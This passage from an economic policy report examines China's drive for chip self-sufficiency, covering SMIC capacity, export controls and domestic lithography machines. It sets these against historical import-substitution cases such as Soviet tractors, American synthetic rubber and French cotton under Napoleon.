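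*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that SMIC's capacity now limits Chinese AI chipmakers more than chip design does. KrASIA reports that central and local officials help decide how much of the country's capacity each designer gets, and that Huawei gets the most.

Estimates of that capacity differ widely. Nikkei's sources put output at under 20,000 advanced wafers a month and said China wanted 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis modelled nearly 50,000 a month in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Goldman Sachs forecasts that supply will grow by 46% a year to 410,000 a month in 2035, which implies only about 9,000 in 2025. Yield could explain much of the difference. If 23% of chips work, 50,000 wafers contain as many working chips as 11,500 perfect wafers,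 so Goldman and SemiAnalysis may be describing much the same factories.

Goldman expects demand for wafers at 7 nanometres and below to reach 619,000 a month by 2035. The shortfall would then be 34%, compared with 92% in 2025. The forecast depends on SMIC tripling its yield and adding 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity every year until 2031. Because it groups all these wafers together, much of what China makes in 2035 could count towards closing the gap even if it is several generations old by then, as it could be if TSMC keeps advancing.

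### The price of making everything at home

In 2021 SIA and BCG estimated what it would have cost for every major chip region, including China, the United States and Europe, to meet its 2019 demand entirely from local suppliers. MUFG's *The staggering cost of semiconductor self-sufficiency* (2022) breaks the estimate down by activity.

| Activity | Upfront investment, $ billion | Extra cost per year, $ billion |
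|---|---|---|
| Design software and basic designs | 10–30 | 3–10 |
| Chip design | 30–95 | 10–35 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 90–275 | 20–60 |
| Materials | 15–40 | 5–10 |
| Manufacturing | 755–785 | 7–10 |
| Total | 900–1,225 | 45–125 |

Factories account for most of the upfront cost but little of the annual cost. Equipment and design make up more than two-thirds of the annual cost, probably because companies in those fields must keep paying for research to stay up to date. A country that budgets only for factories will underestimate the cost of staying independent.

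The estimate comes from an interested party, since SIA's members sell a great deal to China and would lose from a divided world market. SIA and BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), a summary of the study, says self-sufficiency would raise chip prices by 35 to 65%, then calls for $50 billion in US government incentives. But the estimate could also be too low. It covers only 2019 demand, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem* reports that SIA and BCG expected the industry to need almost twice the capacity by 2030. BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) repeats the original range without updating it.

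Goldman more recently forecast that investment in China's chip industry will grow by more than 10% a year and reach $82 billion in 2030. This implies a total of somewhat over $300 billion for 2026 to 2030, about a third of the low estimate for all regions combined. Goldman still expects a large shortage of advanced chips after that spending.

Materials are the second-smallest upfront cost in the table, but they include a chokepoint, the 300-millimetre silicon wafers on which factories make advanced chips. In May 2026 CNews reported that officials had informally told chipmakers to buy 70% of these wafers from Chinese suppliers by the end of the year. The largest Chinese supplier could meet only about 40% of domestic demand, and makers of the most advanced chips still needed foreign wafers. Two Japanese companies dominate that market.

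### Did export controls slow China down?

American export controls deprived China of the best chips but brought its chipmakers customers. An executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chip designers used to go to TSMC or Samsung by default and now turn to domestic factories. SMIC was using 94% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and earned 90% of its revenue in China. Tom's Hardware attributes this recovery mostly to the controls, though demand for AI had risen everywhere and TSMC was raising its prices too. Chinese buyers became willing to try local suppliers once the foreign ones looked unreliable, as South Korean buyers did after Japan restricted exports to their country.

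The controls also strengthened the government's resolve and widened its aim from chip factories to the machines and materials they need, according to Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025). But the programme's fund and 70% target came before the controls, and TechInsights found a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the broadest of them. Huang argued that the policy handed a $50 billion market to Huawei. He was not neutral, since Nvidia wanted to keep that market, but its lost sales did help Chinese suppliers.

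The domestic share of supply can rise during a shortage, as it did in the Soviet Union when machinery imports collapsed. IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments of AI chips in China rose by only about 5% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The think tank cited by Global Times estimated that the value of the world market rose by more than 80% over the same period. Units and values are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that China fell behind in computing power while its self-sufficiency rate was rising. Some of this was Beijing's choice, since it requires companies to seek approval before importing the Nvidia chips that the United States still allows.

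The controls therefore seem to have reduced China's supply of advanced chips so far while speeding up its replacement of foreign chips. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Kwang and Lee that the controls had slowed China in advanced chips in the short term, but that its chipmakers could keep investing because the state did not demand a profit. Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies told DW that China might need "a decade or so" to catch up.

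Both judgements concern a partial embargo. SemiAnalysis attributes part of SMIC's expansion to foreign machines that it could still buy despite the sanctions, and Chinese factories still rely on ASML for advanced DUV lithography. The domestic factories replacing TSMC and Nvidia need foreign equipment to expand.

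## China's chipmaking machines

A chip factory needs hundreds of machines to deposit thin films on wafers, print patterns on them (lithography), etch away unwanted material and measure the results. After the United States and its allies restricted sales of these machines, China set out to replace their makers with domestic ones too. It has done so quickly for some kinds of equipment but hardly at all for advanced lithography.

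### How much of the equipment is Chinese?

The China Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that Chinese suppliers provided 35% of the equipment used by the country's chip industry in 2025, up from 25% in 2024. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (Van Gerven, 2026) gives the association's figures for each type of equipment.

| Type of equipment | Chinese share in 2025 | Change since 2022 |
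|---|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | over 40% | – |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% | up about 6 points |
| Lithography | 18% | up about 10 points |
| All equipment | 35% | – |

Etching and deposition machines treat a whole wafer at once, so they need less mechanical precision than a lithography machine, which has to line up each pattern with those beneath it. Some Chinese models are good enough to interest TSMC, the industry's leader, which has been testing 5-nanometre etching machines from AMEC.

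*China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, an announcement by the research firm Yole Group, puts the overall share at only 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021. It does not define this rate, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes the association's figure as a share of what factories bought. The two figures cannot both be right if they measure spending by the same factories.

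The association's 18% figure for lithography probably does not measure spending. ASML earned about a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chinese companies would have had to sell roughly €2 billion of lithography machines to hold 18% of that market by value. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the oldest of them, won a contract in December 2025 for one machine at about $16 million, and it would have needed to sell well over a hundred like it to reach that total. Most of the 18% consists of equipment for older chips and for packaging, the stage that encloses finished chips. These machines are cheap, so they make up a larger share of machines sold than of money spent.

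Yole's lower figure is therefore probably closer to the share of spending. The investment research firm Bernstein estimates 28% for 2026, which also fits Yole's series better than the association's. But Bernstein expects the share to reach 52% by 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, while Yole forecasts 39% by 2030.

Government policy is pushing up the share of Chinese-made equipment in China's chip factories. Chipmakers that want approval for new capacity reportedly have to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. They can do this without buying any Chinese lithography machines. If lithography takes a quarter of a factory's equipment budget, the owner can import all of its lithography machines and a third of everything else. Volkswagen met Brazil's local content rules in a similar way, switching to local tyres and batteries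 first and local engines later.

### What a lithography machine has to do

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a patterned mask, and a lens projects a smaller image of the pattern onto the wafer. Each exposure covers an area about the size of a large postage stamp, so a wafer needs nearly a hundred exposures. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour and align each layer with the previous one to within 2.5 nanometres, about the width of ten silicon atoms.

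The hardest parts to make are the light source, the optics and the stages, the moving platforms that carry the mask and the wafer. In an immersion machine, the laser has to produce thousands of nearly identical pulses a second. The lens has many large pieces of glass, and a tiny flaw in any of them would blur the pattern. The stages have to start, scan and stop for every exposure without shaking, and the water between the lens and the wafer must not leave bubbles or drops behind.

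EUV is harder because air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, it fires a laser at molten tin 50,000 times a second, producing plasma at about 200,000°C, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. A weak source would therefore make the machine too slow to be useful. The plasma also sprays tin onto the nearest mirror, gradually making it less reflective.

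ASML itself relies on specialists for these parts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* names Cymer for the light source, Trumpf for the lasers and Zeiss for the optics. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 and owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its EUV mirrors and sells them only to ASML.

### Five immersion machines in 2026

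China began making immersion DUV machines in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters story from July, identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. This little-known state-owned company was founded in August 2023 and has taken in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027. Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

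The first customers are the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Most reports expected deliveries later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the first five machines had arrived. Either way, the factories planned to test the machines before using them for ordinary production.

ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Aishengna's planned output is about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and 12% in 2027. The gap in chipmaking capacity is probably larger, but nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or accuracy. If it works at half the speed of an ASML machine, twenty of them would do the work of ten ASML machines. It reportedly prints 28-nanometre chips in one exposure and could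 reach 7 nanometres with several exposures. The Financial Times compared the design with a machine ASML introduced in 2008.

TrendForce reports that most of the machine's parts are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers slowed production in 2026. The optics may be a bigger weakness. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML. As with Russia's MC-21, most of the parts can be domestic while the ones that are hardest to replace are still imported.

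Even an entirely Chinese scanner would need imported photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion photoresist, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Japan dominates that market, and South Korea's experience suggests that replacing Japanese resists will take years.

China has made more progress with dry lithography, the older method that has no water under the lens. In November 2026 SMEE said that its dry machines had helped make more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines, according to *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* in the state-run Global Times. If each wafer went through once, a single ASML machine running at 330 wafers an hour could have processed them all in about three and a half years.

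### Does this contradict the mid-2030s forecast?

A month before the July news, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts developments in AI, published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. It predicted that Chinese immersion DUV machines would not be making 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale until the mid-2030s, and that Chinese EUV machines would not be making 5-nanometre chips on that scale until about 2040.

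The forecast assumes that China will take as long as ASML and its customers did. It uses two methods, each of which gives an early and a late date. One compares the histories of the two industries, and the other matches China's latest prototype to an old ASML machine.

| Milestone and method | How long the West took | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, by industry | 30 years (1988–2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
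| | 27 years (1991–2018) | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, by machine | 8 years (2007–2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| | 11 years (2007–2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, by industry | 23 years (1997–2020) | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| | 23 years (1997–2020) | First serious effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, by machine | 12 years (2008–2020) | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
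| | 14 years (2006–2020) | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The July news is compatible with this forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com presented it as an embarrassment. The forecast already accounted for Yuliangsheng's prototype and its plan for mass production as early as 2027, and five machines on trial are far from large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips. The forecast would look doubtful if SMIC were using dozens of Chinese scanners to make such chips by 2030.

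The record so far gives some support to the assumption that China will move at ASML's pace. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, thirteen years after its first DUV machine. China took about fifteen years to get from SMEE's first DUV machine to Aishengna's immersion machines, although it knew which approach had worked. But SMEE had few customers for much of that time because Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Export controls and the rule on domestic equipment have since given chipmakers reasons to try Chinese machines.

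The DUV dates may be too late. ASML took eleven years, from 2007 to 2018, partly because chipmakers shrank their chips one generation at a time, and nobody was ready to make 7-nanometre chips in 2010. SMIC already makes them on ASML's machines, so a Chinese toolmaker would have a customer that knows the process. But SMIC's low yields would make it harder to tell whether the scanner had caused a fault in a wafer.

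Other forecasts are hard to compare because they use different milestones. According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the bank UBS expects China to make immersion machines in volume by about 2028 to 2031, but not to develop EUV machines within ten years. UBS places China about where ASML was in 2004, three years further back than the AI Futures Project does, so UBS's earlier date for DUV probably reflects an easier goal. A factory can build many scanners before any of them makes 7-nanometre chips profitably.

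### An EUV prototype built by former ASML engineers

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The team built it larger to get more power after failing to match ASML's size.

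The project got its know-how mainly by hiring former ASML employees. Many were recently retired engineers born in China, who knew a great deal and had little to lose professionally. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. A wider drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, begun in 2019, offered bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The Soviet Union had paid foreign companies to teach its engineers, but ASML refused to teach China, so China hired ASML's former engineers.

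Many of the parts were foreign as well. The team salvaged components from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera above each desk records their work, and they receive a bonus when they succeed. Soviet engineers had tried a less systematic version of this with the Fordson tractor. People who once worked on the original machines can explain some of what dismantling them doesn't reveal. But second-hand parts can't supply a whole industry, and Reuters' sources also said that the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the team has struggled to obtain optics like those Zeiss makes.

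The government wants the prototype to make its first working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Commercial production would come later. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines appeared in 2019, after billions of euros of research. If China also needed eighteen years, it would reach that point in 2043. The AI Futures Project gives earlier dates, 2037 to 2039, because it considers the Shenzhen machine closer to the demonstration models that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

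China can skip some of the work that took ASML so long. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before switching to tin, and China can start with tin. ASML's later problem was making the machine reliable enough to earn money. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep that effort going, and their factories helped it find faults. Canon and Nikon never brought an EUV machine to market, despite their long experience in lithography. The Chinese state can cover the losses more easily than ASML could, but it still needs chipmakers to run the machines in their factories and report what goes wrong.

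### Small, fragmented and weak

In March 2026 senior figures in the Chinese chip industry, including a co-founder of SMIC and leaders of YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, publicly warned that the country's equipment makers were "small, fragmented, and weak". Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'* reports that they complained that public money was going to too many competing projects. They called ASML "merely the integrator", because it assembles parts from more than 5,000 suppliers. On this view, China needs a network of suppliers and someone to coordinate it, as well as a company like ASML.

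The executives were partly arguing for more money for their own industry, but the work on EUV light sources supports what they said. At least five Chinese groups are working on this one part, using several different methods.

| Group | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, a start-up | over 15 watts |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 watts |
| A team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology | turns 3.4% of the laser's energy into EUV light, against about 5.5% needed commercially |
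| EUVIC Optics, a start-up | an engineering prototype |
| Tsinghua University | a design based on a particle accelerator |

The light sources in ASML's production machines produce about 600 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Langdao Silex probably measured its light at the plasma, while ASML measures what is left after a mirror has collected it. That would make Langdao Silex's result even weaker than it looks. Langdao Silex displayed its device in autumn 2026 without switching it on. It says that 90% of the components are Chinese and that a commercial version is three to five years away. EUVIC raised only about $7 million in November, according to ixbt.com's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Its founder says the prototype is already suitable for inspecting chips and developing photoresists, which need much less light than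 production.

The basic method for EUV is now known, so there is less reason to run competing projects than there would be if nobody knew which method would work. In DUV, Aishengna had already brought together engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company was founded before the executives gave their warning, so officials had evidently seen the problem for themselves.

Announcements about prototypes also serve other purposes. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may want to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless (Jo, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026). Another South Korean professor said that state-backed projects need to show results to attract money. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, was more modest, acknowledging in October 2026 that China still relies on DUV machines while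 researchers develop EUV (ChinaTechNews.com, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture*, 2026). In the meantime, Huawei is redesigning its chips to shorten the wires inside them, which makes them faster without finer printing.

### Keeping ASML's machines running

For now, China's advanced chips depend on ASML machines that its factories already own. Estimates of their number range from over 300 (IO+) to about 1,400 DUV systems (Korea JoongAng Daily), though the larger figure may include many older dry machines. At the rate it plans for 2027, Aishengna would need fifteen years to replace even 300.

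To prepare for tighter controls, CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, IO+ reports. But the machines need regular maintenance. IO+ claims, without giving a source, that yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing them. Chinese factories already use independent engineers and unofficial spare parts, much as Russian airlines do to keep their Boeings flying.

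The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to leading Chinese chipmakers and servicing the ones they already own. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States acted alone. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November. On 30 November, dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing whether to add the restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress could pass in December. A servicing ban would reduce China's supply of advanced chips long before Aishengna could make up the loss, but would also give every Chinese chipmaker a strong reason to help Aishengna improve its machines.

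## What the cases share and where they differ

Years in the table run from the date in the first column, when a government or company committed to the programme or began building. The price column shows the domestic price divided by the foreign one. A question mark means there is no usable figure.

| Case | What it replaced | Years to first output | Years to meeting most of demand | Capital | Price penalty | Dependence left |
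|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928 | Tractors | 2 | about 5 | $40 million of imported equipment, plus domestic costs | ? | Machine tools, aviation fuel |
| Germany, 1933 | Oil | already producing | 10, for half | ? | several | Romanian oil |
| United States, 1942 | Natural rubber | about 1 | 2 | $700 million | 3.6 | Natural rubber for heavy tyres |
| South Africa, 1950 | Oil | 5 | not reached | $7 billion for the two later plants | over 1.15 in much of the 1990s | Crude oil |
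| Brazil, 1956 | Cars | 1 | about 4 | over $100 million at Volkswagen alone | ? | Machines, designs |
| Brazil, 1977 | Small computers | 3 at most | ? | ? | 1.3–1.9 | Designs, smuggled computers |
| South Korea, 1970 | Steel | 3 | ? | $120 million from Japan for the first stage | ? | Ore, coal |
| South Korea, 2019 | Hydrogen fluoride | 1 | ? | ? | ? | Chinese raw material |
| South Korea, 2019 | EUV photoresist | 2.5 | not reached | ? | ? | Japanese producers |
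| Soviet bloc, 1967 | IBM-type computers | 5 | ? | ? | ? | IBM's designs |
| East Germany, 1986 | Memory chips | 2 (samples) | not reached | about 14 billion marks | about 27, in resources | Smuggled machines |
| Russia, 2022 | Airliners | none delivered | not reached | ? | about 1, for a less capable aircraft | Ageing Boeings and Airbuses |
| China, 2014 | Chips | already producing | not reached | nearly $100 billion in the national fund alone | 1.4–1.5 for advanced chips | Lithography machines, wafers |
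| China, 2023 | Immersion lithography machines | 3 | not reached | ? | ? | Lenses, photoresist |

Apart from Russia's airliners, every product reached first output within about five years, including East Germany's memory chip, so early output is a poor sign of success. The programmes differed much more in how long they took to meet most of the demand, which six have never done. The start dates are also debatable. China's immersion machines took three years from the founding of the company that makes them, but 24 from the founding of SMEE, where some of the newer company's engineers had worked.

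### Importing more in order to import less

Countries that were catching up usually began by importing more. The Soviet Union doubled its machinery imports before cutting them, Volkswagen equipped its Brazilian factory largely from Germany, and Japanese steelmakers trained POSCO's operators. China filled its chip factories with foreign machines long before it could make many of its own. Germany and the United States are the main exceptions, because they were replacing a raw material and their own chemical and engineering firms could build most of the plants. American companies had still learned about synthetic rubber from IG Farben, though.

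Machines and experts usually arrive together, which makes it hard to tell which matters more. In China they were separated by accident. In the 1950s the Soviet Union, which had paid American and German firms to teach it two decades earlier, helped China build copies of Soviet factories. The programme, called the 156 Projects, cost the equivalent of about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. The plants were supposed to receive Soviet machines, along with experts who would stay for three years on average and train engineers, supervisors and technicians. Many projects ran late, and Soviet help stopped when the two governments fell out in 1960. By then some steel plants had received both machines and training, some only machines, and some neither.

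Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed these plants for four decades. For about six years, plants that received only machines outperformed those that received nothing, but the advantage then shrank and was gone after twenty years. Plants that also received training gained about 20% in output and productivity over the machine-only plants within twenty years, and about 50% within forty. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little foreign contact, only the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and replaced their Soviet machines with modern ones. The three groups were similar beforehand, so the comparison is fairly strong, though it covers one industry in a planned economy. The results suggest that imported machines raise output for a while, but that a country also needs training to be able to replace them.

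China later tried to get know-how from foreign carmakers by requiring them to form joint ventures with Chinese firms. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a review of recent research, cites an estimate that this rule improved the quality of the Chinese partners' own models by 4 to 13% between 2007 and 2014. Much of the benefit came from workers who moved from the joint ventures to the Chinese firms.

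### Dependence moves upstream, but not always

In most of the cases, a country that replaced an imported product came to depend on foreign suppliers for what its factories needed. Brazil went from importing cars to importing parts, and then to importing the machines that made the parts. South Korean firms replaced Japanese refiners of hydrogen fluoride but buy the raw material from China. China moved from foreign chips to foreign chipmaking machines, and its own first immersion machines reportedly contain German lenses.

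The synthetic fuel and rubber programmes do not fit this pattern, because coal and grain were available at home. Germany still needed Romanian oil and the United States still needed natural rubber, so both kept importing some of the original product rather than something further up the supply chain.

Moving upstream can make a country safer or more exposed, depending on how many suppliers sell the inputs it then needs. POSCO replaced imported steel with imported ore and coal, which it could buy from several countries. A Chinese chipmaker that stops buying from TSMC still needs lithography machines from ASML, which has hardly any competitors in advanced machines. No country in these cases reached the end of the supply chain, so they don't show what happens when one does.

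### Fixed and moving products

American rubber and Soviet tractors, two of the fastest replacements in the table, used designs that the government had frozen. Soviet-bloc and Brazilian computers, by contrast, stayed years behind American ones.

But even a product that changes slowly can be hard to replace. Germany and South Africa knew how to make petrol from coal but never made enough of it, largely because the plants were expensive. Airliners change much more slowly than chips, and Russia has yet to deliver one made entirely of Russian parts. A fixed design gives engineers time to catch up, but the product may still be too costly or complicated to make in quantity.

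Some latecomers have also nearly caught up in a product that kept improving, as China's YMTC did in flash memory. French cotton yarn is an older example, and provides some of the best evidence that temporary protection can work.

### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

British inventors mechanised cotton spinning in the later eighteenth century, and the real price of the finest yarns fell to a tenth of its earlier level in about ten years. Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. The French government sent industrial spies and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, but in 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies, an early type of spinning machine, compared with 18,000 in Britain. When Napoleon closed the Continent to British goods in 1806, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

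The blockade was much less effective in southern Europe than in the north. British goods for northern France had to go through Sweden or the North Sea island of Helgoland, then overland through Germany. In the south, British merchants could use Gibraltar and Malta, and from 1808 a Spanish revolt against French rule opened a route across the Pyrenees. Some French regions therefore received far more protection than others, although no official had chosen those regions for their promise in cotton.

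Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2015) used this accident to test the infant industry argument. She used shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each department, or French administrative district, before and during the wars. The average distance rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometres overland to 1,055. She compared spindles per thousand people in 1803 and 1812 across 88 departments.

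Spinning grew most where British yarn had become hardest to get. A department with a large increase in distance (the 75th percentile) added more spinning capacity than one with a small increase (the 25th), and the gap was about as large as the average department's entire capacity in 1812. Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain, did not follow the same pattern, so the cause was probably not a general boom in the north.

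The effect outlasted the blockade. Each additional spindle that a department had in 1812 because of protection led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. France also went from being a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter, and cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports by 1828. These exports are stronger evidence that French spinners were competitive than their survival at home, where tariffs on British cotton remained after the war. According to the 2018 version of Juhász's study, the better-protected departments also had higher industrial value added per head into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

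Juhász attributes the rapid response partly to what France already had. Its cotton industry had been about the size of Britain's in the mid-eighteenth century, and by 1806 its spinners had blueprints and help from British engineers. The machines were also cheap. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages and lasted about ten years, so a mill could re-equip as the technology improved. Most French mills probably still worked their machines by hand, so they did not need coal or steam engines. A modern chipmaker must spend billions of dollars to move to a new generation. The cost of re-equipping may therefore matter as much as how fast a product changes.

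French mills still depended on raw cotton, which came by sea and became much more expensive. Napoleon preferred his subjects to wear French wool, flax and silk, and in 1810 he offered a million francs for a flax-spinning machine. In one northern department, ordinary machine-spun yarn cost two to three times the pre-blockade London price. Juhász does not calculate whether the later gains repaid these costs, so her study does not show that the protection met Bastable's condition.

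Part of the cost fell on the first mills. Juhász and colleagues describe later research showing that many of them chose bad factory layouts, and that later mills copied what had worked. The infant industry argument depends on this kind of learning from other firms. But the same review reports that protected shipbuilders in North America switched from wood to metal in the late nineteenth century with little sign that they became competitive abroad.

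Juhász cautioned against using her results to justify protection today. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that infant industry arguments work only for countries behind the technology frontier, and that multinational companies can now move technology and people much more easily. But they can do so only if governments allow it. Countries under export controls today are closer to the position of Napoleonic France, which could not freely buy British machines or hire British engineers.

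### Money, time and people who know how

Money and high priority got American rubber plants built quickly, but engineers still had to redesign the butyl plant repeatedly. China can pay for more chip factories, but high yields also depend on learning that takes time whatever the budget, such as finding out whether a new photoresist damages wafers.

Money saves time when it can buy knowledge that someone already has, as it did for POSCO and Sasol Three. By recruiting former ASML engineers, China is trying to do the same without the supplier's consent.

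Nuclear weapons are a severe test of how much a newcomer still has to learn after getting the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, according to a summary of the research in The Independent. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

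Later programmes had to relearn much of this. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Yet while the Manhattan Project had taken about three years, the Soviet Union took four from the start of its crash programme in 1945 to its first test, and Britain took more than five from its decision in 1947. Missing skills explain only part of the delay, since both countries also had to build reactors and plutonium plants in economies that the war had weakened.

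MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology, not just copy it. A 1960s experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the United States limits this conclusion. Working from public information, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a bomb design within about three years that experts considered credible. But they did not have to build the bomb, and engineering skills matter most at that stage.

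Research spending also seems to do more where skills already exist. Juhász and colleagues cite a study which found that American government research during the Second World War changed where inventions came from for decades afterwards. The whole long-run effect came from the 5% of places that had been most inventive in 1930.

### Enough customers

Small markets kept costs high for East Germany's memory chips and Brazil's computers. Brazil also divided its car market among too many companies. China has made a similar mistake in shipbuilding. According to research cited by Juhász and colleagues, its subsidies for new entrants were wasteful, while those for production and investment worked better.

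But a large market is not enough. Cherif and Hasanov argue that India's attempt to build a car industry in the 1950s and 1960s failed despite its large market, because officials micromanaged companies and gave them the wrong incentives. China had a huge market for lithography machines, but SMEE gained little from it as long as Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML.

Exporting can make up for a small home market, as it did for POSCO in South Korea. Finland, with about four million people, was forced to export after the Second World War, when it had to pay reparations to the Soviet Union in ships, locomotives, cables and engines, which it had little experience of making. Research summarised by Juhász and colleagues found that the municipalities that did this work went on to develop related industries. Finland had a foreign customer that was certain to take the goods, which most new industries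 lack. Exporting is harder for a country under embargo, because the governments that refuse to sell to it may also refuse to buy from it.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Juhász and colleagues explain why industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, has not necessarily failed when the supported industries do worse than others. Economists once judged industrial policy by this comparison, and the supported industries often did worse. A well-run government would give the most help to industries that the market serves worst, and these will still lag if the help only partly solves their problems. A corrupt government would give the most help to its friends, whose industries may also lag, so the figures would look the same in both cases.

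Recent studies avoid this problem by studying accidents, such as Napoleon's leaky blockade or the Sino-Soviet split. Their results are generally more favourable to industrial policy and give good reason to think that protection and training can change what a country makes. But they cannot show whether officials will choose the right industries, because in the best experiments officials did not choose. South Korea's heavy industry drive is closer to a real policy, but Juhász and colleagues think it was almost certainly exceptionally effective. Buyers of Korean steel benefited from the drive, whereas a study of steel policies across many countries found that in developing countries these policies hurt the exports of industries that use steel. The review also argues that governments do not need to pick winners consistently if they can stop supporting losers, but Brazil kept its restrictions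 on computers for about fifteen years.

The cases in the table are weaker evidence than these studies. There are only fourteen, and many are connected. For instance, the American and South African programmes both used German chemistry, and the South Korean planners borrowed from Japan. Governments also chose most of the programmes under pressure from war, embargo or a shortage of foreign currency. That pressure may have made the programmes faster than usual, because governments gave them priority, and more expensive, because officials had little time to compare alternatives.

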